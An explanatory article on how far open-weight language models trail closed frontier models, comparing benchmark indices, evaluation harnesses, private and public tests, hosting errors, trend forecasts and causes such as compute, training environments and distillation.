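Estimates of the lag in months are uncertain because the scores behind them are uncertain. Epoch AI gives the open Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score is at the bottom of that range, GPT-5 had passed it more than eight months before Kimi K2.6 came out. If it is at the top, Kimi K2.6 had no lag, because it was ahead of GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because the closed models' intervals also extend further above their scores than below them, so the models probably share much of the error.

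### The harness behind each index

If a lag remains when every model runs in the same harness, the closed vendors' own tools can't be the cause. Some indices come closer than others to running every model in the same harness.

Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an estimate from item response theory, applied to the firm's own tests. This method comes from school exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, so that students who sat different papers can still be compared. The page doesn't list the tests that go into the Progress Index, but Artificial Analysis publishes the set-up for its related Intelligence Index:

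| Test | Kind of work | Weight | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects with many files | 15% | Stirrup, without internet access |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source projects | 15% | Stirrup |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% | mini-SWE-agent |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 10% | mini-SWE-agent |
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks across business applications | 5% | The test's own |
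| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 15% | None listed |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert questions | 10% | None |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 10% | None listed |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | None |

Five of the nine tests, which carry 60% of the weight, give models tools, and every model gets the same tools within a test. If the Progress Index uses the same set-ups, Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month lag doesn't come from Claude Code or any other closed harness. A shared harness can still suit one model better than another, as Claude Code and OpenCode did on SWE-bench Verified, but this could favour either open or proprietary models.

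The systems still differ in their use of fallbacks. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as deployed systems, in which another model may answer when the first one refuses.

The ECI doesn't meet the condition. It combines scores from 59 tests. Epoch AI runs 13 of the tests itself and takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and for 14 from developers' own reports. When a model has several scores on one test, such as from different effort settings or hosting companies, Epoch AI uses the highest. At least 16 of the tests are agent tasks that need tools, such as operating a desktop computer, while many of the older tests are plain questions. Differences between harnesses could therefore account for part of the four-month average lag.

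They are unlikely to account for most of it, because the US government's CAISI controlled the harness and found a longer lag.

### Lags measured in a fixed harness

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about 8 months behind the frontier and roughly level with GPT-5. Three of CAISI's nine tests were agent tasks, and on those every model ran in ReAct with the same token budget. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick those with the largest gaps. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked only about 2 months behind.

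CAISI also used item response theory. In its version, a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}.$$

CAISI then rescales ability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

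The gap varied greatly between tests:

| Test | Access | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 71 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 78 | 44 | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 79 | 46 | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 81 | 74 | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 96 | 90 | 6 |
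| FrontierScience | Public | 79 | 74 | 5 |
| Three maths competitions, averaged | Public | 98 | 96 | 2 |

The open model was far behind on both non-public tests, CAISI's own PortBench and the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-2 set. This suggests that its developer had tuned it to public tests, but differences in difficulty between the tests probably explain part of the pattern. The model's largest gap was on a public test, and the maths tests leave almost no room for a gap because both models score close to 100%.

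CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag of about six months. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and performed like GPT-5.2, which came out the previous December. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on the private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The two models were within about two points on all three maths competitions.

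*Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (2026), by the investment firm Gradient, compares Kimi K3 with the best closed models in July 2026. Gradient used results from Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, and tried to keep only private tests that run every model in a fixed harness. It found almost no gap in some fields and a wide one in others, but did not give the lag in months.

On the overall Vals Index, the open model Kimi K3 scored 74.7%, nearly level with the proprietary models Claude Fable 5 (75.1%) and Claude Opus 5 (74.8%). Kimi K3 also nearly matched Fable 5 at extracting answers from long credit agreements, with 71.6% to Fable 5's 71.8%. But Opus 5 led Kimi K3 in legal research by 55.3% to 44.2%. Opus 5 also ranked first of 76 models at assigning medical billing codes, where Kimi K3 ranked 18th, and first of 90 on a test of mortgage taxes, where Kimi K3 ranked 33rd.

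Parts of the comparison fall short of Gradient's own standard. SWE-bench Verified, one of its examples of parity, is public. Gradient also states that Artificial Analysis runs everything in Stirrup, but the published set-up contradicts this. It argues that Kimi K3 lacks expert knowledge by comparing the model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience in law (37.7%) and health (37.5%) with Fable 5's 61% across all subjects, which is not like-for-like. The Vals AI results in law, medicine and tax are better evidence because they compare both models on the same questions.

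Gradient also shows how much a fixed harness can change a comparison. Moonshot AI reported that its open model Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the company's own harness, Kimi Code, while Vals AI measured 80.9%. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.6% in Vals AI's runs, or 81.3% if tasks on which a fallback model helped count as failures. Depending on which scores are compared, Kimi K3 leads by up to 7.0 points or trails by up to 3.7.

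### Private tests against public ones

A broader comparison covered 17 tests, eight of them private, from 2023 to 2026. The researchers set score thresholds on each test, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. This gave about 110 crossings. On private tests, open models were 8 to 10 months behind, almost twice the 4 to 6 months on public tests.

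Suppose a closed model first passes 40% on a test in September and an open model first does so the following January. This counts as a four-month lag, dated to January. Thresholds that no open model has crossed don't count yet, so the current average leaves out any test on which open models have stopped crossing new thresholds.

The scores did not all come from the same harness. METR and the makers of two other private tests each ran all the models themselves, but some public scores came from developers or from leaderboards that accept different harnesses. All the tests in the "reasoning" category, which had the largest lag, were also private. As with CAISI's results, the difference between private and public tests may therefore reflect the kind of task as well as secrecy.

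Developers can tune a model to a public test without copying its answers, by building many practice tasks that resemble it and using them for reinforcement learning. The model then improves more on that kind of task than on others. Lambert suspects that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading US companies do, because they want to appear close behind. But he thinks it would be naive to explain their success that way, and describes the models as genuinely strong.

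Closed developers can tune to public tests too, so tuning shrinks the measured gap only if open developers do it more or gain more from it. The private test results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if something lowered open models' scores specifically on private tests.

### Errors by hosting companies

Evaluators with private tests don't want the questions to leak. An open model's developer usually offers its own paid interface, which would be the natural reference for how the model should perform, but Epoch AI says these interfaces often have weaker data guarantees than other hosting companies. Evaluators may therefore send private tests to those companies instead. If the companies run the model badly, open models lose points mainly on private tests.

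Epoch AI measured the problem on GPQA-Diamond. It ran five open models through different hosting companies, kept everything else the same, and averaged four runs. The scores differed between companies for every model, for several reasons:

- Some companies rejected requests because too many had arrived.
- Others returned empty answers, or cut answers off before the stated length limit.
- Amazon's service didn't receive the effort setting for gpt-oss-120b from the intermediary that passed on the requests, so the model scored the same at low, medium and high effort.
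- A few answers ran past the ten-minute time limit, and now and then a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

The hosting companies served the then-new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI observed that hosts also served other new releases worse at first and fixed the faults over time. This affects measurements of the lag, because evaluators want to test a new open model as soon as possible, when hosting errors are most common.

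The format of the requests can also affect a model's score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that one of its models scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a customer service test, through the company's own interface than through the standard Chat Completions format.

In the experiment, Epoch AI counted every request that still failed after three retries as a wrong answer. For its published scores, it normally repeats a run until there are no errors, so failed requests should affect those scores less. Errors that make an answer slightly worse without causing the request to fail are harder to notice.

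CAISI's results show that hosting can't be the whole explanation. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced some of the developers' published scores. For GLM-5.2, it used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, without which the model's maths scores were 5% to 10% lower. The two models still scored 34 and 36 points below GPT-5.5 on PortBench. The better explanation for that gap is tuning to public tests or a real weakness on this kind of task.

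### Whether the lag is shrinking

In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend in the Intelligence Index and found that open models' lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, didn't take the date seriously and repeated the calculation on 18 separate Artificial Analysis tests. Their average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the predicted date, but used a different index, the Progress Index.

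Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about open models in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning era (from o1-preview to an updated DeepSeek-R1) and 4.8 months in the current era of agents (from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6). They conclude that the time halves with each era.

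Three eras are little evidence of a trend, and the size of the last drop in the lag depends on which closed model is chosen. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Claude Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, so by that measure the lag fell by less than a third from 8.5 months.

An open model that catches up with the first model of an era can still be behind the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, so better models were out by the time Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5.

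Cloutier and colleagues ran most of the tests themselves using the same software, and took the rest from Artificial Analysis and another leaderboard. Kimi K3 may rank above Claude Fable 5 on their combined score, but they prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this difference partly to products such as Claude Code and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells financial projections for Anthropic and OpenAI and advertises them repeatedly in the article. Its customers want to know whether open models threaten those companies' profits, so it benefits from making the race look dramatic.

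In the comparison of 17 tests, by contrast, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. These results can all be correct, because each is based on a different set of tests and a different starting point, and all of them show open models still behind.

### Other causes of the lag

Developers of closed models usually have more computing power for training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, 11 times as many as Kimi K2.5, although it labels the GPT-5 figure as speculative. But more computing power doesn't guarantee a better model. By an equally speculative estimate, Grok 4 took 86 times as many calculations as Kimi K2.5, yet it scores slightly lower on the ECI (147.4 against 148.2). Kimi K2.5 came out half a year after Grok 4, so its developer, Moonshot AI, had more time to learn from others' methods.

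Lambert puts more weight on reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository or an accounting program, with a way to score the model's work. According to Lambert, a few leading US companies pay enormous sums for new environments and datasets, and followers, many of them Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. That would produce a delay much like the measured one, because followers would reach the leaders' earlier level only once they could afford the material, and by then the leaders would be training on something newer.

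The delay should be longer in fields where the data are private. Programmers have published huge amounts of code, but law firms, hospitals and accountants keep most of their work private. Lambert expected in April that open models would struggle more in these fields. In July, Kimi K3 matched the best closed models on coding but trailed them in law and medicine, as he had expected. Gradient offers a similar explanation and estimates that the companies spend at least $10 to $15 billion a year on expert reasoning. Gradient invests in start-ups that help businesses build on their own expertise, so it stands to gain if the gap persists.

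Search might reduce the part of the gap that comes from missing facts, as it did in the Japanese finance exams. It would help less with professional judgement, such as deciding which precedent matters in a case.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, helps keep the lag short because it lets followers copy some of a leader's abilities without paying for the original data. The White House accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks that people who treat distillation as the main reason for Chinese progress underestimate the role of the purchased environments.

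The causes of the lag may also differ between stages of training. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi judged that model to be at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He thought it was closer to the frontier in post-training than in the earlier pre-training stage. That is a personal judgement, but it fits the explanation that followers can buy or copy post-training material more easily than they can match the leaders' computing power.

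All these lags are measured from a closed model's release, which can come months after its training ends. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos Preview in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5. Amazon Ergo's lag on 3 December would be about 290 days instead of 177 if measured from the end of training. Open models also have a delay before release, so the true difference in development time is probably between the two figures.
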